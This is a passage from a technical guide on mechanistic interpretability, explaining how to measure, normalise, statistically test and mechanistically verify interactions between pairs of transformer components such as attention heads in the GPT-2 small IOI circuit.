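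In the IOI circuit, the pair of heads 5.5 and 8.6 has an interaction score of +0.50, while the pair 2.2 and 7.3, whose single effects are much smaller, has a score of +0.004. To compare how strongly the two pairs interact, we have to divide each score by some measure of scale.

### Dividing by the total effect or by the single damages

One option is to divide the score by the total task effect, the damage from ablating every component under study. This cancels the units and makes it easier to compare models that start from different logit differences. In the IOI data of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the +0.50 score for heads 5.5 and 8.6 is 14% of the 3.68 lost by ablating all 144 heads.

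The result isn't a share of a whole, though, since ablating the IOI circuit alone causes a loss equal to 129% of this "total". Dividing every pair's score by the same number also leaves their order unchanged, so pairs with large single effects still rank highest.

The total effect can be close to zero on individual prompts, which makes the quotient very large. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows this for a related ratio. They change a prompt from a corrupted version to the original and divide the effect that passes through a circuit by the effect in the full model. The distance of this ratio from 1 is the circuit's "unfaithfulness".

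On one prompt about subject-verb agreement, GPT-2 small's unfaithfulness was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 connections and about 80 with a larger circuit. Across prompts, very high values occurred where the full model's effect was near zero. The gap between circuit and model, before dividing, tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the extreme ratios came mostly from the small denominator. For an interaction share, it is safer to average the score and the total effect over prompts before dividing.

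Several published scores instead divide the joint damage by the sum of the single damages. This adjusts for the size of the single effects, but the ratio is unstable when they are near zero or have opposite signs. The table shows three invented pairs, first with their original values and then with each single damage lowered by 0.02, a plausible measurement error.

| Pair | Single damages | Joint damage | Excess damage | Joint damage ÷ sum | Excess damage after the shift | Joint damage ÷ sum after the shift |
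|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both matter alone | 0.50, 0.40 | 1.10 | +0.20 | 1.22 | +0.24 | 1.28 |
| Mutual backups | 0.02, 0.03 | 0.60 | +0.55 | 12 | +0.59 | 60 |
| One helps, one harms | 0.30, −0.28 | 0.20 | +0.18 | 10 | +0.22 | −10 |

The excess damage rises by 0.04 in every row. The ratio barely changes for the first pair, but it increases fivefold for the backups and changes sign for the last pair. Anyone who takes a ratio below 1 to mean that a pair are complements would then get the last pair wrong, because its excess damage is positive throughout.

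In a real example, ablating head 8.6 does 1.21 of damage and ablating head 10.7 improves performance by 1.25, so the single damages add up to −0.04. Ablating both does 0.59 of damage, so the ratio of joint damage to that sum is about −15. If ablating 8.6 did 1.26 of damage and the excess damage stayed at +0.63, the ratio would be +64. The ratio is therefore least reliable for the pairs people most want to find, because a good backup does almost no damage when ablated alone.

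### Shares that stay between 0 and 1

If neither component ever hurts performance, we can choose denominators that keep the result between 0 and 1. Each component then makes a contribution of at least zero whether its partner is intact or ablated. In terms of damages, this gives four conditions:

- with the partner intact: Di ≥ 0 and Dj ≥ 0
- with the partner ablated: Dij − Dj ≥ 0 and Dij − Di ≥ 0

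The interaction score is Δ = Di + Dj − Dij. For complements, Δ is positive, and we can write it as

Δ = Di − (Dij − Dj)

The bracket can't be negative, so Δ is at most Di and, by the same argument, at most Dj. Dividing Δ by the smaller single damage therefore gives a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose ablating one component lowers performance by 1.0, ablating the other lowers it by 0.8, and ablating both lowers it by 1.2. The score is 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, and the share is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The weaker component contributes 0.8 when its partner is intact and 0.2 when its partner is ablated, so three-quarters of its contribution depends on the partner.

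For substitutes, Δ is negative, and

−Δ = Dij − Di − Dj

Neither Di nor Dj can be negative, so −Δ is at most Dij, and −Δ/Dij lies between 0 and 1. This ratio is the share of the joint damage that the two single ablations don't account for. A pair of perfect backups scores 1, because damage appears only when both are ablated. For the mutual backups in the table, the share is 0.55/0.60 = 0.92, and the measurement error changes it only to 0.98.

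On these scales, heads 5.5 and 8.6 have a complement share of 0.50/1.08 = 0.47, compared with 0.004/0.06, or about 0.07, for heads 2.2 and 7.3. MLP blocks 1 and 2 in the circuit for choosing a later year have a substitute share of 0.216/1.107 = 0.20. Complement and substitute shares have different denominators, so a value of 0.5 on each doesn't indicate interactions of equal strength.

A share has no units, but it still depends on the shape of the metric. The two heads that each add 2 to a logit difference of 0 do not interact in logits, but their substitute share in probability is 0.28/0.48 = 0.58.

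The bounds don't hold when a component is harmful. For example, heads 8.6 and 10.7 have a substitute share of 0.63/0.59 = 1.07. If the IOI circuit is treated as one component and the other 118 heads as another, the complement share is 2.52/1.44 = 1.75, because those heads become harmful once the circuit is ablated.

For complements whose single damages are both positive, the share exceeds 1 if and only if at least one component becomes harmful when its partner is ablated. Substitute shares are less informative about harm. They exceed 1 only if the single damages add up to less than zero, so one component's benefit can offset the other's harm and keep the share at or below 1. If any of the four contributions is negative, reporting all four is better than quoting a share.

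Noise can also push an estimated share outside the bounds, particularly for complements when the smaller single damage is close to zero.

### Why the four runs should share prompts

Suppose a researcher estimates each of the four mean scores from a separate sample of prompts, each with standard error s. The variances of independent estimates add even when the estimates are subtracted, so the interaction score has variance 4s² and standard error 2s. A single damage uses only two of the means, so its standard error is about 1.4s. The interaction is harder to measure because its standard error is larger and the interaction itself is often smaller.

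Using the same prompts in all four runs usually makes the estimate of the interaction much more precise. A prompt's difficulty raises or lowers all four scores together, and this shared effect cancels when the researcher computes the interaction on each prompt. The standard error is the standard deviation of these per-prompt interactions divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

The gain depends on how the runs vary together. Aghilar and colleagues derive the variance of an interaction estimate from matched runs. For n prompts it is

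[sum of the four variances − 2 × (adjacent covariances) + 2 × (diagonal covariances)] / n

The four adjacent covariances are between runs that differ in one component, such as "both intact" and "only i intact", and the two diagonal ones are between runs that differ in both. Matching reduces the variance only if the adjacent covariances add up to more than the diagonal ones. If all four runs have the same variance s² and every pair of runs has correlation ρ, the standard error falls from 2s to 2s√(1 − ρ), which is about 0.63s when ρ is 0.9.

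The interaction between head 10.2 and the Name Movers averages −0.26, with a standard deviation of 0.24 across 1,000 prompt pairs, so the 95% confidence interval is about ±0.015. If each run had instead used its own 1,000 prompts, and logit differences had a standard deviation of 2 across prompts, the interval would be ±0.25. That would barely exclude zero, even with four times as many prompts.

Under resample ablation, component i should get the same replacement value in the joint run as when it is ablated alone. Otherwise the difference between the two replacement prompts adds noise to the score.

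Aghilar and colleagues also measured how much matching reduces variance, using ten heads of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. For all 45 pairs of heads, the variance of the matched estimate was between 108 and 9,807 times lower than that of an estimate from four separate samples, with a median of 886 and a mean of 1,674. The median corresponds to a standard error about 30 times smaller.

These figures show the effect of matching contexts, not of sharing prompts. Aghilar and colleagues took the scores from a stored table in which every entry was already an average over 30 prompts. In their matched runs, all four terms shared a context, meaning that the same set of other heads was intact, while the separate samples drew a new context for each term. Scores vary greatly between contexts, so matching them was bound to help. Someone who tests a pair only in the otherwise intact model has already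 fixed the context and can't gain anything more by matching it.

Matching can also increase the variance. On a network trained on the three-way XOR, the adjacent covariances were smaller than the diagonal ones, and the separate samples had 0.86 times the variance of the matched ones. Matching removes variation that the runs share, but not variation in the interaction itself.

### Bootstrap intervals and the stability of rankings

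A bootstrap interval is useful when there is no simple formula for the standard error, as with a share. From 1,000 prompts, the researcher draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all four scores for each prompt together. The researcher then recomputes the score or share, repeats the process several thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. If the share's denominator is sometimes close to zero, the interval will be very wide because the share is poorly estimated.

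The interval applies only to the kind of prompts in the sample. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small's circuits for subject-verb agreement fall into two groups according to the sentence template, with almost no connections in common. A thousand prompts from one template can therefore give a precise score that doesn't hold for another. With many templates, the researcher can resample whole templates instead of individual prompts. With only a few, a separate score for each template is more informative.

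In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) used the bootstrap to test how stable whole circuits are. They studied IOI, subject-verb agreement and the later-year task in GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. They created 100 resampled datasets, ran an automated circuit-finding method on each, and compared the resulting circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

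The average overlap was 0.561. It ranged from 0.33 for the instruction-tuned Llama on the later-year task to 1.00 for GPT-2 small on subject-verb agreement, and was 0.67 for GPT-2 small on IOI. Overlap was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. The high figure for paraphrases seems to conflict with the results of Wu and colleagues, but the two studies used different methods. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject-verb prompts, and they averaged over each dataset before extracting a circuit, whereas Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts.

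To see where the instability begins, Méloux and colleagues also ablated single connections in GPT-2 small exactly, without the usual approximation. A connection's effect typically had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean, which is small enough that an average over 100 prompts would be accurate to within about 10%. The approximate method was noisier, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean, and cut-offs then turned small changes in the scores into different circuits. Wu and colleagues' improved scoring method gave overlaps at least as high as the standard one, which supports the view that approximation partly causes the instability.

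Exact four-run tests avoid the approximation, but interactions seem to vary more from prompt to prompt than single effects do. For head 10.2 and the Name Movers, the standard deviation across prompts is 0.9 times the size of the mean. The ratio is 1.2 for head 11.2 and about 17 for head 10.10, whose positive and negative interactions nearly cancel.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They didn't test pairwise interactions, but a list of the strongest pairs also depends on a cut-off, so a researcher could apply the same check by recording how much the list changes between resamples.

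### Searching through thousands of pairs

GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads. If none of them interacted, we would still expect about 515 to pass a test at the 5% level by chance. This expectation holds even though the tests aren't independent, but the actual number could be far from 515 because all the pairs share the intact run and each head appears in 143 of them. One unusual sample can therefore affect many scores at once.

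The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A pair then must be about 4.6 standard errors from zero instead of 2. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It holds the smallest p-value to the full correction, the next to a correction for one test fewer, and so on until one fails. Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected proportion of false positives among the results that pass, which suits a search that will lead to further tests.

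*Empirical Margin Sensitivity*, for example, compared the depth of two kinds of neuron in six medical models, and two of the comparisons gave p-values of 0.002 and 0.011. Holm's method multiplies the first by 6 and the second by 5, which gives 0.012 and 0.055. Benjamini-Hochberg multiplies the first by 6 and the second by 6/2, which gives 0.012 and 0.033. The second result is significant at the 5% level only under Benjamini-Hochberg.

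The paper's search for important neurons also shows how to separate selection from testing. The researchers screened neurons on one set of questions, then tested 451 to 512 candidates per model on a different set, with a cut-off that an unimportant neuron would pass about 2.3% of the time. They therefore expected at most 10 to 12 false positives per model. In each model, 38 to 66 neurons passed, so false positives should make up no more than 18% to 27% of those neurons. The same calculation works for pairs of heads. If 1,000 of GPT-2 small's pairs passed a test at the 5% level, up to about half could be false positives.

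Held-out prompts make the correction much less severe. A researcher could rank all the pairs on one half of the prompts, keep the top 50, and test only those on the other half, correcting for 50 tests instead of 10,296. Choosing pairs in advance based on what the heads do also reduces the number of tests. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairings of S-Inhibition and upstream heads. Chance would produce about two intervals that exclude zero, split between the two signs, but all 36 intervals excluded zero on the same side.

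The top pairs in a search also look stronger than they are, because a pair is more likely to reach the top if error makes its score larger in absolute value. Suppose every score has a standard error of 0.02. If no pair interacted and the errors were independent, the largest of 10,296 scores would still be about 0.08 in absolute value.

This problem remains even when the interactions are real. If the true scores followed a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.02, the best estimate of a pair's true score would be its measured score times 0.69, which is 0.03²/(0.03² + 0.02²). A pair that measured 0.12 would score about 0.08 on new prompts, on average. The shrinkage is probably milder for the largest scores in a real network if most pairs hardly interact and a few interact strongly. Scores from held-out prompts don't have this bias,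 so those are the scores to report.

Correction can't show that an interaction is large enough to matter. Transformers contain many non-linear functions, so most pairs of heads probably interact a little, and with enough prompts nearly all of them would pass any test. Heads 2.2 and 7.3 pass an uncorrected test with a score of only +0.004. Setting a minimum score in advance, such as 0.05 logits, and requiring the whole confidence interval to lie beyond it would exclude such pairs.

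## How to test whether a redundancy or synergy is genuine

Someone who calls a redundancy or synergy "genuine" may mean any of three things:

- **Non-additivity.** On the chosen metric, the joint effect differs from the sum of the single effects by more than noise would explain.
- **A robust sign.** The interaction score keeps its sign when the researcher changes the metric and the ablation baseline.
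- **A mechanism.** An identified process inside the network links these two components and produces the score.

Non-additivity can hold without the other two. The two last-layer heads that interact only through the final LayerNorm have a score of −0.52, and more data would not remove it. But converting each output back to its value before normalisation, which is an increasing transformation, brings the score to exactly zero. Neither head takes the other's output as input, so no mechanism links them either.

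A chain and a threshold can produce the same four values, so a robust sign doesn't establish a mechanism. A real mechanism can also lack a robust sign. For example, a backup that already helps a little in the intact model will usually fail the invariance test, even if it responds clearly to the ablation.

Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Four runs and a confidence interval can support the claim that the effects are non-additive, but only for the metric, baseline, context and prompts tested. The claim that the sign is robust needs the invariance test, repeated with other baselines. A claim about mechanism needs further runs that intervene on the signals passing between the components.

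### Three worked pairs

The table gives logit differences for three invented pairs, with their interaction scores on three metrics.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both intact | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| A ablated | 2.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| B ablated | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Both ablated | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Score in logit difference | −1.7 | +1.8 | −0.7 |
| Score in two-way probability | −0.21 | +0.18 | −0.21 |
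| Score in odds | −12.2 | +16.8 | +5.3 |
| Sign-invariant? | yes | yes | no |

In pair 1, ablating B alone changes nothing, and ablating both does far more damage than ablating A alone, so no increasing metric can make the score positive. In pair 2, B contributes nothing once A is ablated, and no increasing metric can make the score negative. Both components of pair 3 help in every state, so the sign depends on the metric, and switching from probability to odds reverses it. A researcher who measured only probability couldn't tell pair 3 from pair 1, because both score −0.206.

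The verdicts on pairs 1 and 2 each require two values to be exactly equal, which real measurements can't establish. Suppose each of the four averages has an independent standard error of 0.05. The score for pair 1 is then −1.7 ± 0.2 (two standard errors), so the effects are clearly non-additive. But B's contribution with A intact is 0 ± 0.14, and if its true value is even slightly above zero, the pair fails the invariance test. The same problem applies to pair 2, for B's contribution with A ablated.

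It helps to ask how extreme a metric would have to be to reverse the sign. If B really contributes 0.14 in pair 1, the metric would have to be at least 12 times as steep, on average, between 2.86 and 3.0 as between 1.0 and 2.7. A pass mark between 2.86 and 3.0 would reverse the sign, but probability and odds fall far short of that ratio. The required ratio is about 13 for pair 2 but only 1.9 for pair 3. The first two signs are therefore secure in practice, even if they narrowly fail the formal test, and I would report this ratio alongside the test's yes-or-no result.

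None of this says anything about the ablation baseline, because all four values in each column share one. The researcher has to repeat the runs with another baseline and check how much of the signal each baseline removes. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* offers a scale for this. It pairs each prompt with one that has the opposite answer and places any replacement value v at

λ = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

where a and a′ are the component's activations on the prompt and its partner, and m is their midpoint. A λ of +1 means that the component keeps its own activation, 0 means that the difference between the prompts is gone, and −1 means that the component has its partner's activation.

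Suppose a component writes 4 on true statements and 0 on false ones. In a balanced dataset its mean is 2, so mean ablation gives λ = 0 on every prompt. Zero ablation gives λ = −1 on true statements, where it reverses the component's deviation from the mean, and λ = +1 on false ones, where it changes nothing. An average score under zero ablation would therefore mix full reversals with prompts where nothing was ablated. If mean and zero ablation gave scores with different signs, the first explanation to check would be this difference in ablation strength.

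### A fifth run

If B comes later in the network than A, one more run narrows down the mechanism. The researcher ablates A again but holds B at its activation from the intact run, so B can't respond to the loss of A. Subtracting the ordinary A-ablated score from the new score gives the part of the interaction that comes from B's response. The rest comes from how later parts of the network, or the metric, combine the outputs of A and B.

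The table applies this to the three pairs. Each pair has two possible mechanisms that would give identical results in the original four runs.

| Pair | Possible mechanism | A ablated, B free | A ablated, B held | Part from B's response | Rest of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B is an active backup | 2.7 | 1.0 | −1.7 | 0 |
| 1 | A and B are passive duplicates | 2.7 | 2.7 | 0 | −1.7 |
| 2 | B passes on what A wrote | 1.0 | 2.8 | +1.8 | 0 |
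| 2 | A later neuron needs both | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | +1.8 |
| 3 | B is a partial backup | 2.0 | 1.3 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | A later neuron saturates | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | −0.7 |

In the chain, for example, A adds 0.2 directly, and B adds 1.8 by passing on A's message. If B is held fixed while A is ablated, the message still arrives, so only the 0.2 is lost.

Real pairs will often fall between these rows, and the fifth run then gives the size of each part. It doesn't show which route carried the change from A to B, or which later component combined their outputs. If A and B are in the same layer, B can't respond to A, so the fifth run adds no information.

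### Testing for an active backup

An active backup should do more when A is missing, and the compensation should stop when B can't respond. The test has three steps:

1. Measure B's direct effect on the answer's logit with A intact and with A ablated, using the same LayerNorm divisor both times.
2. If it rises, ablate A again with B held at its intact-run activation.
3. Check that the score falls by about as much as B's direct effect had risen.

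Fixing the LayerNorm divisor matters because B's contribution to the logits can otherwise rise even if B doesn't change. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in Pythia-160M and looked at the 2% of tokens where it had mattered most. The final LayerNorm divisor shrank on 91% of those tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They suggest freezing LayerNorm during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation.

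Gong and colleagues ran the holding step on the IOI circuit. They removed the three Name Movers and froze the heads their method had identified as backups at the outputs they had in the intact model. The logit difference dropped sharply, so those heads were evidently responsible for the repair, at least as a group.

They also checked that the heads respond specifically to losing the Name Movers, rather than to any similar damage. From 5,000 random sets of three heads, they kept the 16 that best matched the Name Movers in depth, damage to the task and how far they shifted the output. When they removed these sets instead, a backup outranked another head only about 40% of the time, compared with 94% when they removed the Name Movers. A study of a single pair could use the same control by ablating heads that resemble A in layer and damage but have a different function.

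Even a good ranking doesn't establish whether each head is a backup. The average precision was 0.557, where 1 would mean that the eight known backups filled the top eight places among 141 candidates. The ranking also uses only the size of a head's effect on the output, not its direction, so a head that becomes more harmful can score as highly as one that becomes more helpful. Step 1 avoids this by measuring the answer's logit.

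Holding B at its intact activation can't distinguish a backup from a component that already cancels part of A's output in the intact network. The compensation disappears in both cases, because a B that cancels A's output continues to do so when held. Ablating B alone separates the two cases, as in the toy models of McGrath and colleagues.

Another check is to reduce A's signal in steps. A component that activates only when A fails should stay flat until A's signal drops below some level and then rise, whereas the effect of one that always opposes A should shrink in proportion to the signal. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* reports this test on a true-or-false task in four language models. The experimenters first found the one or two neurons in each model that carried about half the verdict, then reduced that signal in steps and measured 81 later components.

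The response had a slope reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 components, and 52 of those pushed against the signal. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at two further doses with a median error of 9% of each component's range. This makes a sharp switch unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a gentle curve, as the paper acknowledges. The experimenters chose components whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the count doesn't show that most compensation in language models is released opposition.

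The test can also miss real backups. If three heads share the backup role, the other two may compensate when one is held, so it's worth holding all the candidates together as well as one at a time. A backup that acts through later components may also show no rise in its direct effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* suggests this is why earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers.

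### Testing for serial dependence

If B depends on A, then cutting the connection between them should do much the same harm as ablating B. Path patching makes that cut. It changes A's output only where B reads it and leaves every other component reading the real thing. For a direct connection the steps are:

1. Run the model intact and save the outputs of A and B.
2. In the residual stream that B reads, swap A's output for its ablation baseline, and recompute B's output from this altered input.
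3. Run the model once more with A intact and B's output set to the recomputed value, letting everything after B respond.

If pair 2 is a chain, this run should give about 1.2, the same as ablating B. If a later neuron needs both components, the run should give 3.0, because B doesn't use A's output. Repeating the four-run test with the connection cut throughout is more informative. For the chain, the four values become 1.2, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0, and the interaction score falls from +1.8 to zero.

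*Copy Suppression* (2023) describes an experiment of this type on the IOI circuit's two Negative Name Movers, which normally attend more to the right name than to the wrong one. The researchers replaced only the input these heads received from the Name Movers, using activations from sentences with unrelated names. The difference in attention fell to 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10, so the preference came almost entirely through that input. The experiment measured attention, not the logit difference, so it establishes the link but not how much of any interaction score the link explains.

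Path patching also distinguishes two arrangements that look the same when a researcher ablates whole components. In what Heimersheim and Nanda call mediation, A affects the output only through B. In amplification, A affects the output directly, while B takes A's output as input and boosts or cancels the signal. Cutting A's direct route to the output reduces performance only under amplification.

A null result from path patching is weak evidence that B doesn't depend on A. A's information may reach B through a third component, which patching the direct path would miss. Other heads may also give B the same information, as several Induction heads do for one S-Inhibition head, so removing one head's contribution barely affects B. Patching also changes the norm of B's input vector, and therefore the scaling in B's LayerNorm, so part of a positive result may be unrelated to the information A provides.

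A preliminary check of the weights can help choose which pairs to test, without running any ablations. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* compares the direction in which the main neuron writes with the directions that later components read. Closer alignment was associated with a stronger measured response, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. But alignment correlated about as well with each component's ordinary effect on the task. It also ignores indirect routes and doesn't predict the sign.

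### Testing for passive duplicates

Philosophers distinguish overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient, from preemption, in which one cause acts and another would replace it if it failed. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) applies the distinction to neural networks and classifies backup heads as preemption. According to the paper, overdetermination is likely to be very common, since a single MLP block has many neurons acting at once and some probably have similar effects.

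If two components are passive duplicates, either should be enough without the other, and neither should change when the other is ablated. Pair 1 roughly meets the first condition, scoring 3.0 with only A intact, 2.7 with only B intact, and 1.0 with neither. The second condition only needs testing on the later component, because the earlier one can't respond to it. The test compares the later component's activation with the earlier one intact and ablated. It doesn't use an output metric, so it avoids most of the problems caused by a metric's curvature or ceiling.

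Passing both checks doesn't prove that the two components carry the same information. They might favour the same word for unrelated reasons, such as grammar and topic. To distinguish these cases, the researcher needs prompts that remove one cue and keep the other. If the components are true duplicates, their effects should rise and fall together across these prompts.

Since a third copy can hide the redundancy between two others, the researcher should also repeat the test with other likely copies ablated.

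### Testing for saturation

Saturation makes part of the response flat. An all-or-nothing ablation misses this flat part, but ablating in steps reveals it. Suppose A and B each send a signal of 2 to a later unit, and the researcher turns both signals down together. The columns show three possible units.

| Share of both signals kept | Unit adds them | Unit passes on at most 2 | Unit passes on only the excess over 2 |
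|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interaction score | 0 | −2 | +2 |

A flat stretch near the intact end goes with substitutes, and one near the ablated end goes with complements. The researcher should also track B's activation, because an active backup can also keep the output steady while A fades.

Next, the researcher repeats the four runs on prompts where the output can still rise or fall substantially. If the score shrinks towards zero, a ceiling or floor on the output was probably producing it. If the score stays the same size, saturation of the final output is unlikely to explain it, though a neuron inside the network could still be saturated.

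Picking those prompts by something outside the four runs, such as the sentence template or the score on a paraphrase, avoids the bias that comes from picking ones with a middling intact score. The intact score enters the interaction formula with a plus sign, so keeping prompts where it happens to be low tends to push the interaction score down.

Both steps have limits. Half of an activation that represents "Mary" may not represent anything the rest of the network can use, so the network may behave unnaturally in the intermediate runs. The network may also use different components on harder prompts. A flat stretch shows that some part of the network responds non-linearly, but not which part, so the researcher still has to measure the suspected neuron's input.

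### Models with known structure as controls

Before trusting any of these tests on a real model, it would be good to see them succeed on a network whose structure is known. The usual candidates are compiled transformers, such as the 129 Tracr-compiled ones in the InterpBench benchmark collection. Most of these are a poor test of interaction methods. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found interactions below 10⁻⁵ for every component and pair of inputs in 99 of them, so a method that always returned "no interaction" would be right about all 99.

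The cause is that Tracr gives every variable in the program its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A component can therefore interact with the rest of the model only if a later operation combines its output with another quantity that the replacement prompt changes, for example by comparing two counts. Even in the other 30 programs, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where ablating the component changed the output.

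These figures concern the interaction between one component and everything that bypasses it, not between two chosen components, so they don't prove that every pair in the 99 programs has a score of zero. Still, compiled models are mainly useful for catching false positives, and they can hardly show whether a method finds real interactions.

InterpBench also includes more realistic networks, trained to carry out the same computations as the compiled ones but with more ordinary-looking weights. Their components may well interact more, since training needn't keep the variables apart. These networks are not easy to produce. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports applying the same training to 30 further candidates, of which only 8 passed a check that the new network reproduced the original. The paper also notes that there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit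 for a real transformer, which is why constructed networks are needed.

A better control would contain planted pairs whose interactions are known in advance. Chen and colleagues did this on a very small scale with their one-layer toy transformer. They ran three automated circuit-finding methods on versions with an AND unit, an OR unit or a plain adder. The methods found or missed the heads as the researchers' account of noising and denoising predicts.

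That experiment tested whether the methods find the heads, not whether an interaction score gets the sign or mechanism right. The model also has a single dimension, no noise and perfect gates, so almost any four-run test would classify it correctly. No published study seems to have planted graded pairs in a larger network and run a whole interaction analysis on them. A useful set would include at least:

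- an AND pair and an OR pair in which each component also has some effect alone
- a backup that replaces only part of what is lost
- a component that opposes another in the intact model
- two additive components followed by LayerNorm

The researcher would hide the labels, apply the full procedure with realistic prompts and noise, and count how often it recovered the right sign and mechanism.

Another control takes less compute and works in any model. It treats one head as two identical components, each writing half of the head's output. Ablating one of them means moving the head's activation halfway to the baseline, so three runs are enough. If the logit difference is 3.0 with the whole head, 2.6 with half of it and 1.0 with none, the two halves have an interaction score of 3.0 − 2.6 − 2.6 + 1.0 = −1.2. The halves can't respond to each other, so this score comes entirely from how the rest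 of the network responds to a weaker signal. A similar score for two real heads of about that size would not be evidence that one backs up the other.

### What to report

Evaluations of whole circuits have a similar problem, since changing the type of ablation can reverse which circuit-finding method comes out best. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a paper on a software toolkit for this work, responds by reporting several checks side by side instead of one number. For an interaction between two components, readers need the following:

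- **The four raw values**, so that they can work out the single damages, the score on another metric and the invariance test for themselves.
- **The sign convention**, including whether the number is an interaction score or excess damage.
- **The metrics**, with logit difference among them where the task allows it.
- **The baselines**, with the source of any replacement prompts and whether both components drew on the same one.
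- **The context**, meaning which other components were intact.
- **The prompts**, with their templates, their number and the share that gave each sign.
- **Confidence intervals** for the score and for any near-equal values on which the verdict depends.
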